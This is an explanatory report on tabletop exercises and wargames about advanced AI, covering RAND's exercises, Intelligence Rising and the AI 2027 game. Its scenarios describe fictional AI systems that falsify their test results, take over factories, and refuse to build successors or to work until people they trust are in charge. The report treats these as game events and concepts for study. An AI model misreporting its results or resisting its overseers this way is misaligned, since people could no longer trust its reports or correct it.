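# Tabletop exercises about artificial general intelligence for non-technical audiences

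## What a tabletop exercise about advanced AI is

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people in assigned roles talk through their decisions as a fictional scenario unfolds. Emergency managers use these exercises to prepare for disasters, and armies have used a competitive version, the wargame, since the late eighteenth century. Since about 2018, researchers and policy institutes have run both kinds about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Players act as governments, AI companies and sometimes the AI itself, while the AI in the scenario approaches or surpasses human ability.

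The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) officially defines the tabletop exercise in its doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), which lists "changes in perceptions about plans, policies, or procedures" among the format's possible aims. The doctrine also advises organisers to remind players that the exercise is a no-fault environment, where bad decisions have no consequences. Some organisers of AI exercises hope for a larger change than FEMA describes, because they want players to see the technology itself differently.

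### The parts of an exercise

An exercise starts from a scenario, a short account of the date and the state of the world. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, set the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that politics and diplomacy were otherwise unchanged. RAND's exercises last two hours and involve ten to 16 people, with no preparation. Other scenarios begin further along. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance hosts the *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a local session of a game by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. It opens in January 2028, just after an American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee.

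Each player has a role, often with a sheet describing what that person or organisation wants and can do. RAND asks only for light role-play, so whoever plays the Treasury Secretary speaks for the Treasury's interests and need not imitate any real Secretary. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) recommends that players act realistically but sometimes take unlikely actions. As a rule of thumb, about one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening.

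Players take their turns in rounds. In Avin and colleagues' game, each round represents one or two years and includes time for negotiation, secret moves and public moves. A session has four to eight rounds. During a round, players may receive an inject, which is a piece of fictional news or intelligence that forces a decision. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAIWIRE, an open-source exercise that consists almost entirely of injects. Players draw a random AI incident, then a series of random injects, and respond to each one. A small group can finish in about 20 minutes.

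The facilitator runs the session and, in most AI exercises, also decides the outcome of each move. In the debrief afterwards, participants step out of role and say what they learned. Some organisers then publish an after-action report, which describes what participants did and what the organisers conclude from it.

### One inject, from paper to ruling

In an invented example, nine university faculty sit at three tables, playing the US government, the Chinese government and Halden, a fictional American AI company. The scenario has reached the spring of 2028. Halden's newest model does most of the company's own research, and Halden is perhaps four months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. The facilitator hands the US government table an intelligence report that two Halden engineers have told an official the model is altering the test results it reports to them, and that Halden's managers have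 kept this quiet. The table has 15 minutes to decide how to respond.

The player acting as President wants the model switched off tonight. The Commerce Secretary asks what law would allow that. Nobody knows, so they ask the facilitator, who says an emergency order would probably stand for a few weeks before a court stopped it. The Defense Secretary objects that Beijing would hear of a shutdown within days and use the time to catch up. They agree instead to send government inspectors into Halden secretly and have the President say publicly only that talks with China on AI safety would be welcome. Across the room, the players representing Halden, who have not seen the report, use their own secret move to give the model more computing power.

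Now the facilitator has to decide what happens, and no rule covers the case. She judges that inspectors who have never seen the model have a one in three chance of finding the altered results, announces that a five or a six on a die means success, and rolls a three. She tells the whole room that the inspectors found nothing conclusive, that Halden's model has finished designing its successor ahead of schedule, and that a newspaper has learned of the inspection. The next round begins with the Chinese table knowing that Washington is worried about something.

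The facilitator's own judgement determined much of that outcome. Another facilitator might have given the inspectors even odds, or decided that the extra computing power changed nothing, and the players would have faced a different situation and perhaps drawn a different lesson. Real exercises involve similar rulings. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session in Paris of Intelligence Rising, a game that grew out of Avin's work. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which is a defensible judgement but still one person's.

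The debrief is partly a remedy for this. In Avin and colleagues' version, the facilitator reveals whatever was hidden (in the example, how long the model had been falsifying its results), players assess how well they served their role's goals, and anyone who disagreed with a ruling records the disagreement.

### Discussion exercises, wargames and the rules of play

In a discussion exercise, all the players are on the same side, and nobody plays against them. RAND's players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the President on national security, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs it. In the first turn of the scenario that Smith and colleagues report, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and the attacker is unknown. In the second turn, set a week later, the team learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. This news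 is scripted, so the team receives it whatever they recommended in the first turn. The format therefore shows how a group reasons about a problem, but it gives much less evidence about whether the group's answer would have worked.

A wargame has opposing sides, and the consequences of each move shape the next, as at the three tables above. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions* makes nearly the same distinction between tabletop exercises and games, though it allows for tabletops in which the facilitator works the players' decisions into the story. Organisers use the words more loosely. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) calls an event for members of the US House of Representatives both a war game and a tabletop exercise. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the members all played American officials and advisers, and a purpose-built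 AI agent simulated the Chinese attacks. Who can act against whom is a better guide to the type of exercise than the label.

Exercises also differ in how much they rely on fixed rules. In free play, players may try anything and the facilitator judges the result. Avin and colleagues ran their game this way for its first two years and report that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They then built a version with more fixed rules, in which eight players run two governments and two companies. Each organisation has a limited supply of AI "talent" to assign to projects, and players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. A chart shows which technologies must be developed before others, and a score called "world chaos" tracks global instability.

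Free play lets players pursue any idea they come up with, but its sessions differ so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across them. Fixed rules make sessions comparable, but they also mean that the designer makes judgements months in advance that the facilitator would otherwise make on the day. Players are less likely to notice and dispute those earlier judgements.

### The AI ideas that players meet

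Players need only a few ideas, and AGI is the one with the least settled definition. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others stress how quickly such a system could go on to exceed them. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), on a game about relations between states, defines AGI as human-level ability in most, if not all, domains. The definition affects what players discuss. A team that pictures a very large supply of competent office workers will talk about jobs and growth, while a team that expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) to follow within months will talk about whether anyone can still check what the system is doing.

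AI that speeds up AI research connects the two pictures. If a model can do the work of the engineers who build models, the next model arrives sooner and does that work better, which speeds up the one after it. Nobody knows how far this would go before a shortage of chips, electricity or time for experiments slowed it down. In a game, it leaves players less time to respond. If a legislature needs a year to pass a bill, the technology the bill describes may be two generations old by the time it passes.

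A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing out their goals line by line, and a system can learn to get the score without doing the task. Halden's model, with its doctored test results, is a mild case. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In RAND's cyberattack scenario, the agents have spread through machinery around the world and begun taking over factories, and no one knows why.

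The last idea is a race between companies or states. Each competitor fears coming second more than it fears a careless mistake, so each has a reason to skip the tests that would reveal a misaligned system. The Defense Secretary objected to the shutdown for this reason. Players with no technical training grasp the idea at once because arms races and price wars work the same way.

### Who plays

This report focuses mainly on players who are a low-context audience, meaning people who have not followed AI research or the debate about its risks, however expert they are in their own field. They usually have some experience with the kinds of tasks they are given in the scenario.

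- **Faculty** know their disciplines. Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day session in which faculty played governments and companies such as OpenAI through a possible bioattack, cyberattacks and rising international tension. An epidemiologist in that room knows how long an outbreak can spread before anyone notices, and an economist knows what a bank run looks like.
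- **Legislators and their staff** know what can win a majority, which committee will claim a subject and how voters take bad news. The House members had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the private companies that run them, and elected politicians make choices of that kind all the time.
- **Officials** know who has the legal authority to act and how long it takes several departments to agree. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, put 15 to 20 senior officials at a time into the role of Cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France.
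- **Military and intelligence personnel** are used to deciding on partial evidence. They know how little a low-confidence report is worth, and how an adversary may read a precaution as a threat.

Few AI researchers know any of this well. Conversely, Avin and colleagues found that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about or can do, but lacked the same understanding of a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory. RAND deliberately mixed technical and non-technical policymakers because it reasoned that a real crisis would involve both.

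### From 2018 to 2026

By the end of 2019 Avin and colleagues had spent two years on their game and tried it at more than 30 events, each with three to 70 participants. The idea spread slowly. In March 2022 an online post, *Wargaming AGI Development*, proposed such games as something new, and a commenter pointed to Avin's work. As late as 2024 another post, *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*, called for exercises with decision-makers in government and industry, and a reply mentioned at least two efforts already under way. The format spread in 2025. Georgia Tech held its faculty pilot that April, RAND began its cyberattack exercises in the spring, and in September 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement met in Warsaw for the *AGI × Animals Wargame*. By October, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year and more than 1,400 player hours, which works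 out at about 13 people a session. In April 2026 *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reported on ten more RAND exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus that AI had helped to create. The European officials' results and the House members' game followed in July 2026. The House game is only marginally about advanced AI, because its scenario concerned AI at the level of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had already built.

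### What the exercises are supposed to do

Organisers claim three different purposes for these exercises, and a session can serve one while failing at another. The oldest claimed purpose is to explore strategy. Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several actors' decisions at once and nobody has a good list of the options. An analyst working alone tends to give every actor the moves the analyst would make, whereas a group of players with opposed goals will surprise each other, and some of their unexpected moves may be worth knowing about in advance. The exercise is only informative about strategy if the players behave at least roughly as the real actors would.

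Other organisers care more about letting people experience a future they do not expect. Avin and colleagues cite an observation from the 1970s that readers reject predictions unlike their own but accept equally strange events once they have happened. In a game, the strange event has already happened by the second round. In *Utopia or Oblivion?*, which discusses wargames outside AI, Gartenstein-Ross and Urban (2023) describe one school of futures research that aims more to unsettle people's notions of the future than to forecast it. Their own game began in 2026 and jumped to 2036 halfway through, so players had to live with their earlier decisions. The danger is that a vivid game can persuade people of a false forecast as easily as a true one.

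The third purpose is rehearsal. Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to settle most of its AGI policy in advance, and they expect policy to grow out of crises. If they are right, it helps to rehearse a crisis beforehand and notice which plans and legal powers are missing. *Rehearsing the Future*, a 2025 post in favour of such exercises, compares the benefit to muscle memory. The benefit depends on how closely the real crisis resembles the script.

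An opposing view is that the exercises mainly return their designers' assumptions. *Wargaming AGI Development* describes a military game for student teams in which the designers had made quantum computing enormously valuable. The American team spent a huge part of its budget trying to get it, and failed. In the discussion under the post, one participant attributed quantum computing's value to the game's assumptions, which designers of AGI games should be able to vary. The result could also be read as a finding about how states pursue decisive technologies. Another participant doubted that anyone could design useful scenarios about something so speculative. The person replying conceded that an AGI game would have no predictive power for now, but argued that it would give players shared, concrete situations against which to check their ideas of how things might go.

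## Intelligence Rising and the case for exploring AI strategy through play

Intelligence Rising grew out of role-plays that Shahar Avin and his colleagues began in 2017. Its designers have published an argument for exploring AI strategy through play, a description of their rules and a study of 43 sessions, so readers can compare the designers' hopes with the results.

### Why play out a future instead of writing it down

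Someone forecasting AI competition has to guess what China would do if it fell behind, how the United States would respond, and what the leading company would do while the two governments watched each other. Each guess depends on the one before. Avin and colleagues argue that a single expert can't work through many such steps and falls back on a story in which one thing leads smoothly to the next. In a role-play, players with different goals make the decisions, and afterwards they can look back and find the ones that changed what happened later.

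The designers cite some experimental evidence for role-play. Green, Graefe and Armstrong asked people to forecast what the parties to real conflicts would decide. Experts and novices both did badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place, while groups that took on the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. This is a good reason to prefer role-play to solitary guesswork about a conflict, but a weaker reason to trust a game about AGI, because Green's team could check its groups against what had really happened, and nobody can do that yet for a game set in the 2030s. The designers also cite a less favourable experiment, in which Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people identical data and got different forecasts depending on the role each person was playing. Avin and colleagues take this as a reason to use large and varied groups.

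The other purpose is teaching. *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Avin works, lists three aims. The first is to make "radically transformative AI" and its risks feel more plausible. The term means AI that changes most of life so deeply that society could not in practice go back. The other two aims are to pass on lessons from AI governance research and to study how players think about such a future.

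Exploring and teaching sometimes call for different games. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would come away thinking it might be quicker than they had expected. A fast game also kept the politics familiar, since few people could convincingly play a president in 2050. By 2024 the designers had decided, "to our chagrin", that the sped-up rate had been surprisingly accurate. They may well be right, but a government can't use the game to learn how much time it would have, because the designers set the pace in advance. Avin and colleagues warned players about the fast timeline in every debrief. The 2025 paper classes the game as primarily a teaching tool that is also useful for exploration because players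 can try almost anything.

### From a three-person role-play to five versions

In July 2017 Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, and acted out an AI future with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. According to CSER, it "did not end well". Over the next two years Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the free-form game. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Avin also traces the game to his comparison of methods for studying the future, which identified high-quality role-play as an important one.

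In the free-form game, players could take almost any role, from a defence minister to an advocacy group or the United Nations. The facilitator sometimes spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player beforehand to work out the role. In one game, three players led the United States, China and the European Union until 2035. By then unemployment was 17.1%, though a basic income and other social services kept most people content. China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had also built an AGI, and sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe.

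Over time the designers reduced the number of roles, because they found that teams with no AI research of their own and no power to regulate anyone else's had little to do and rarely changed the outcome. In September 2019 a five-day workshop in Oxford produced the first structured version, with two governments and two companies. The drawback, Avin and colleagues admit, is that every player sees the future from the position of someone powerful.

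Their paper on the game, presented in February 2020, therefore draws on about 30 mostly free-form events and a small number of structured games. Its early findings are tentative. Players with many research options often picked at random or settled for the first one that looked good enough. In almost all games, they kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had proved risky. Cooperation on safety helped everyone and was often necessary for a good ending.

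The pandemic then pushed the game online. Testing of the online version began in April 2020, using shared slides and voice channels, and in-person play resumed in 2022. CSER lists five versions altogether:

- a role-playing game that people play online;
- a role-playing game that they play around a table;
- a board game for teaching;
- a free-form exercise for big groups;
- a second free-form exercise, which trains AI researchers and senior decision-makers.

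CSER says each version is for a different audience but identifies the audience only for the two free-form ones. The structured versions suit a wider range of people and need less expertise from the facilitator, because the rules determine more of what happens. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (March 2025), Gruetzemacher said that a game takes four to five hours, or about three in abbreviated form, and that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He also said he wanted to bring it to a Washington audience, especially members of the Trump administration.

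A charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay now runs the game. The Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry lists an income of £306,497 for the year to April 2025, up from £231,685 the year before, according to Open Charities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay*. A 2026 documentary film also called *Intelligence Rising* is separate from the Cambridge game, and the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* page credits the film's wargame to Marc Warner.

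### How a round works

The 43 games in the study took most of their rules from the online version, which has four teams, usually of two or three people each. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play an American technology company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has scores for hard power (its ability to use force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a supply of AI talent, which in later games stands for researchers, data and computing power together.

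*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slides that introduce players to the game, describes four to six rounds of about half an hour. Each round covers two years and runs roughly as follows.

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private.
2. Each team chooses two actions, at least one of them public, and assigns all its AI talent to research or products. A team can do its research in secret. Nobody knows what the others have chosen.
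3. The facilitator resolves all the choices together, rolling several six-sided dice for an action. A five or a six is a success.
4. The facilitator tells the story of what happened, adjusts the scores and reveals any new technology.

The two-action limit matters because governments always have more problems than they can deal with. A team that spends one action on winning an election and another on Taiwan has none left for AI safety that round. Having more resources improves a team's odds when it rolls the dice. If one success is enough, a team succeeds a third of the time with one die and about 70% of the time with three.

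Technology advances along two tracks, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and reward in increasingly complicated environments. A team that develops a general language model gains a point of talent, because researchers want to work where the exciting results are. The model then unlocks new products and capabilities, such as "prompt continuation", which earns a point of budget, and "automated propaganda", which earns a point of soft power. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build radically transformative AI, either as an AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues its own goals, or as comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that do separate jobs.

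The game includes two kinds of risk. First, many applications bring a "concern", such as unemployment or disinformation, and unaddressed concerns reduce a shared global stability score. If the score reaches zero, everyone loses. Second, a team that deploys radically transformative AI at the end of the game rolls for whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves its chances. If the system is unsafe, everyone loses. Several teams often deploy in the same final round, and each rolls separately, so two teams with a 70% chance each would have only a 49% chance of both succeeding.

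A team wins by building transformative AI safely or by holding a three-point lead in any one power for a full turn, so a government can win without building advanced AI. These rules don't allow a shared victory, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum.

### One session, move by move

Five people played one online session, with Gruetzemacher as facilitator. Two were the American government, and the other three played China, Tencent and Alphabet.

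China's player had played before and knew about the three-point rule. From the first round, China secretly put large resources into cyber power. Its first two rolls failed, but the repeated investment still built a lead. In public, it asked the United States and Alphabet to share their technology and spoke warmly about safe AI. Alphabet hired researchers, spent a round rebuilding its budget with new products, and then, under pressure from both governments, turned to safety research and advertised itself as a responsible company.

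The American players spent six years of game time negotiating a treaty with China. The US would stop Alphabet from making AI more capable, China would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. The treaty had no arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing, such as OpenAI, kept making AI more capable. China's player copied out the final draft in a hurry and left out a promise not to hack anyone, and the American who signed it didn't notice. A naval clash near Taiwan nearly ended the talks, but both sides backed down because the treaty depended on peace.

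Then China came close to winning on cyber power. One of the Americans quietly told Alphabet that the government would ignore it if the company broke the treaty to develop cyber weapons. Alphabet went further and publicly researched human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. The American team had already used both its actions, and it didn't think of a response in the roughly two minutes it had left.

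China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers in the same round. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent, so it rolled a single die for AGI and failed. The Americans tried to join a Chinese-led coalition, but their roll failed and Congress refused. A newly elected American president launched nuclear weapons at China's technology companies and cyber forces. China won the cyber contest anyway, spent years testing comprehensive AI services, and succeeded on a ten-sided die roll to determine whether they were safe. China then used the services to establish communist rule worldwide.

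Gruetzemacher thought it was fairly plausible that Alphabet could have hidden an AGI project from its own government, though he would have wanted dice to decide whether it succeeded. He found it much less realistic that a company would break a treaty its own government had led and then announce that it had. The move surprised him, and by then the rules no longer allowed it to be made secret. Alphabet's player had wanted to do the research secretly but had not understood how secret moves worked, and this confusion was part of the reason the war started.

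China's player had other doubts about the game's realism. Real governments would not have known so clearly that Alphabet was about to build AGI, an American collapse would have caused a worldwide recession, and the game gave a handful of people far too much control over events. This player had also asked for China, expecting the others to be kind people who cared about AI safety and would cooperate too readily, and wanted to teach them a lesson about ruthless opponents. The session is therefore poor evidence about how Beijing would treat a treaty, but better evidence for the designers' claim about teaching. The American player who had told Alphabet to go ahead was unnerved afterwards by how easily he had risked the treaty to stop a rival from winning, and said he had never before had a gut sense of how a few bad minutes could lead to disaster.

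### How the 2025 study collected its evidence

A copying mistake can decide how a single session goes, so patterns across many sessions are more useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher, who all helped design the game.

Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out what people know without letting them simply agree with each other. He first prepared notes for each facilitator from forms they had filled in after their own games. The forms, which existed for only 17 of the 43 games, recorded the main events and how strongly each of 11 themes had featured. The group chose to ask what policymakers need to hear, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring,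 and how the facilitators' own views had changed. Each facilitator then wrote a list of answers alone, and Saeri led a session in which they sorted the answers into groups.

The preprint of *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) calls Saeri an independent party. He was independent of the games, but he is also one of the paper's four authors. His procedure should have made the facilitators' lists less alike than an open conversation would have. But the lists were still based on recollections rather than measurements of what players did, and "most games" in the paper usually refers to a shared impression rather than a count.

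The players were not typical either. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The other 38 were arranged by existing groups, including university courses, student groups, think tanks, insurance companies and four AI companies. Twenty-one games took place in Britain and seven in the United States, and eight were fully remote. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to. Players read in the introductory slides that they are there because of their "unique background in the development or regulation of AI technologies". At least 39 of the 43 games included some players with expert knowledge, so at most four could show how a group made up entirely of newcomers behaves.

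### What the facilitators saw

When research was public, companies almost always raced each other. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then neglected it as the end of the game approached. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, and in a few, players used nuclear weapons. No team that had built radically transformative AI chose to delay deploying it because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Three facilitators are unlikely to have forgotten an exception, so this is probably the most reliable observation in the study. Its meaning is less clear, because the choice came in the final round of a game that players could win by deploying.

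Teams sometimes paused before anyone had reached that level, and those games often avoided catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic.

The facilitators also report that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States, and that both governments were generally more responsible than the companies. However, most players came from the United States and Europe and were more comfortable acting as Western leaders. The facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal is necessarily accurate. The observation about China is better evidence of how Western players imagine the Chinese government than of how it would act.

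Only a few games produced a treaty to slow AI down or develop it jointly. In those games, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it was keeping to the agreement, and cheating was easier if the players had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict checks. The facilitators came to think that a treaty must promise each side that it will keep its own system of government, since otherwise the losing side has a strong reason to attack before the other side wins. This idea seems useful even if the games are unrealistic, because people can assess the reasoning without having played.

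**Cybersecurity.** Theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events across the games. One bloc often led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a theft in the last round could wipe out years of advantage. Players who had neglected security were often taken by surprise. The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power was sometimes more destabilising than building up military power, perhaps because teams could do it in secret, whereas everyone could see an army growing. The game's secret-move rule makes this possible, but cyber weapons are also easier to hide than armies in the real world.

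In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation's factories. This damaged trust and slowed AI development but did not stop it. American elections were also disruptive. The facilitator decided them every two rounds by rolling a die and judging the state of the country. The facilitators thought that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually the most damaging, because other states could no longer rely on earlier agreements. They also found that even American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so some of the disruption may have come from the acting.

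Governments generally reacted late. Some players in government teams were still working on misinformation and data rules while companies were close to automating most jobs, and global stability typically fell from seven out of ten to two or three by the fourth round. The designers say they built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. The players' delay is therefore a finding, but the rules determined how quickly it hurt them.

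### What the designers concede

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list most of these problems themselves. The same three people designed the game, ran it, supplied the evidence and wrote it up with Saeri. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they may have pushed the stories in particular directions, knowingly or not. They regularly exchanged lessons between games, so their recollections are not independent. They also sometimes ruled differently on the same kind of move, such as nationalising a company. They grouped online and in-person games, although in-person players were more attentive and more creative. Clients paid for 22 of the 43 games, and the facilitators received a fixed fee for those, though they often chose to work unpaid.

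The game also underrepresents smaller AI firms. Its companies are established giants, and start-ups appear only as occasional shocks, but by the time of the study smaller firms were producing some of the best systems. The designers left out games that used a new "policy tree", a set of rules introduced in 2023 to reflect newer research on governing advanced AI, so the results describe the game before that change. They would like other teams to build and run their own games so that people can compare the results.

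In answering Saeri's third question, the facilitators reported on themselves. Running the game for years had made them more worried about a war over AI. It had also made them more willing to accept China winning the AI race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy, because they thought this far better than a global catastrophe. These are real changes of opinion, but the facilitators were three specialists who had sat through the game many times and were reading about real AI progress throughout.

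From talking to players during and just after games, they also believe that players' views can change a great deal. The preprint refers to a separate evaluation of participants, led by Lara Mani, as forthcoming. When the journal version appeared in February 2025, that evaluation was still under way and unpublished.

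## The AI 2027 exercise and the case for experiencing very fast AI progress

One round of Intelligence Rising covers two years. In the exercise built around the scenario AI 2027, a round takes about as long to play but covers only one to three months, and most sessions still end with superintelligence. Avin and his colleagues sped up AI progress in Intelligence Rising partly for teaching purposes, while the AI Futures Project based the pace of the AI 2027 exercise on its own forecast.

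That forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses its AI to build better AI. Superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The story then splits into two endings, depending on what a few powerful groups decide, and one of the endings is disastrous for humanity.

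"More than a dozen" exercises, with hundreds of different people, informed the AI 2027 scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, which counts over 30 runs of the exercise in all. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, had worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, and he and three colleagues wrote the scenario's content. AI 2027 now supplies the exercise's starting point and pace, and the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance recommends that players read it beforehand. If a session unfolds much like AI 2027, that is weak evidence for the forecast, since the players began with the same assumptions and may have had the plot in mind.

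### Why act out a story that anyone can read

AI 2027 is free and takes much less than an afternoon to read, so the exercise needs some advantage over the text. The AI Futures Project generally thinks that detail matters. *AI 2040*, which announces the group's next big scenario, explains that both scenarios were meant to work events out step by step, without relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia.

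An exercise applies the same idea to decisions. A reader of the scenario learns in one sentence that the President hesitated. The person playing the President has half an hour to decide, with advisers who disagree and a rival who may be lying, and by the end of it the AI is several months more capable. The player also has to act on only what the President would know, while the narrator tells the reader things that the characters don't know.

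Conflicts of interest are also easier to underestimate when you read about them than when you play them out. Most readers would agree that a company should stop and test a model that behaves suspiciously, but it's harder to agree when you are playing the head of that company and China is running a stolen copy of the model. Another player, acting as your safety team, may be wondering whether to tell the press. Steven Adler, an AI safety researcher who played the AI in one session, writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the exercise aims to help participants better understand the dynamics of rapid AI development, so that they handle them better if they ever arise.

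This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly testimony. The AI Futures Project reports that the exercise has helped its own thinking and that of many participants. But those participants had given up an afternoon to play, and their reports can't show that they learned more than they would have from reading. One past player was unsure that such a long session was necessary. The AI Futures game takes six hours or more, and this player thought a different simulation that took an hour and a half might have taught about as much.

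### Where the game starts and who is in it

The original version starts in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built a superhuman coder. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone with enough computers run it. Research is accelerating on both sides.

The AI Futures Project has the players take over at this moment because it is the last one at which the project's forecast feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thinks governments are unlikely to intervene in a major way before someone automates the work of a research engineer, and no AI company is likely to become secure enough to stop China in the near future. After April 2027, it expects major governments to consider extreme moves.

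Starting late is a sensible use of four hours, since players face hard choices almost immediately. But it also means nobody can improve the company's security before the theft, pass a law that needs two years of preparation, or build trust with Beijing over several summits. A congressional staffer could come away believing that only drastic measures work, because the exercise started too late to try gradual ones.

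The exercise works with 8 to 14 people. Adler's session had a dozen, including a President, a Chief of Staff and one man who represented the entire AI safety community. The organisers chose people for their roles, and players drew on experience in fields such as AI and national security. The Montréal community lists roles for the American government, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves, with separate roles for the leading company's leadership and its safety team. Players are supposed to act as the real actor would, given what that actor knows and wants.

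Dividing the company among several players is a good way to show newcomers that people within a company can disagree. Most of the other roles give the opposite impression, because one person can't act out the disagreements within the AI safety community or among the press and public. This makes bargaining much easier than in reality, since one player's promise commits a whole country or movement.

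According to the AI Futures Project, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have played, as have congressional staffers and journalists.

### A fixed clock and a random set of goals

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in April 2027 and superhuman AI about nine months later, at the end of the year. If each turn covers three months, players have three turns, or an hour and a half, to respond. If each turn covers one month, they have nine turns, or about four and a half hours. In either case, a government that spends two turns gathering information has used a good part of its time.

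In Intelligence Rising, teams assign talent to research and roll dice to see whether it succeeds. In the AI 2027 exercise, AI improves at the pace set by the forecast. Players can interrupt it by agreeing to a pause or attacking data centres, and the AI can interrupt it too. In one session, all the AIs were misaligned, and they largely refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted that they could control them. But players can't discover that AI research has simply become harder and that they have another five years to prepare. The preset pace is good for teaching the consequences of delay if progress is this fast, but players can't learn from either exercise whether it will be this fast.

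In this exercise, by contrast, the person playing the AI determines its goals before play begins by rolling dice or drawing from a range of possibilities. Some sets of goals are aligned with what people want, some are misaligned and some are a mixture. Adler connects this to his belief, shared by the AI 2027 team and many other researchers, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as we want. If so, the first very powerful AI might have good values or bad ones, and its developers might not be able to tell which.

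The random draw puts players in the same position. In one game the American AI was aligned, but the other players didn't know it. When the Western players tried to use its abilities, the AI kept holding back, and they were horrified because they took this as a sign of misalignment. The AI's player explained after the game that they had been aiming for a smooth transition. These players had to decide how much to trust an AI without knowing its intentions, whereas a player who knew from the start that the AI was dangerous would learn to resist it.

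On the other hand, the draw makes the AI's starting values a matter of luck, and the safety team arrives too late to influence them. Whoever sets the odds is also making a forecast. Someone who thought developers were already fairly good at giving AI systems acceptable values would put more good outcomes in the draw, and more sessions would presumably end well. In another game, the AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge. One participant thought that session was unrealistic, partly because it had started with an optimistic mix of values.

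The game also simplifies the number of AIs. After one session, a commenter objected that the future would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals, because companies can give the same model different instructions. An organiser agreed that there would be many, but said that the largest five groups in the game held about 90% of the world's computing power and money, so it was reasonable to focus on one to four of them. This makes the game playable, but it also means that players spend little time on a world in which power over AI is widely spread.

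The facilitator, whom the Montréal organisers call "Reality", handles everything else and also plays the rest of the world. The past player who had also tried a shorter simulation wished that both games could respond accurately to creative strategies, and felt that the game master's limited time for quick rulings held both back. Short turns make this worse, because a fast scenario rushes the facilitator as much as the players.

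The AI Futures Project reports that results vary. Governments are sometimes inattentive while the leading company takes over, and the AI is sometimes obedient and sometimes misaligned. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have reached a world war. The cyberattacks are the least surprising of these, since the game begins after a successful theft.

### Playing the AI

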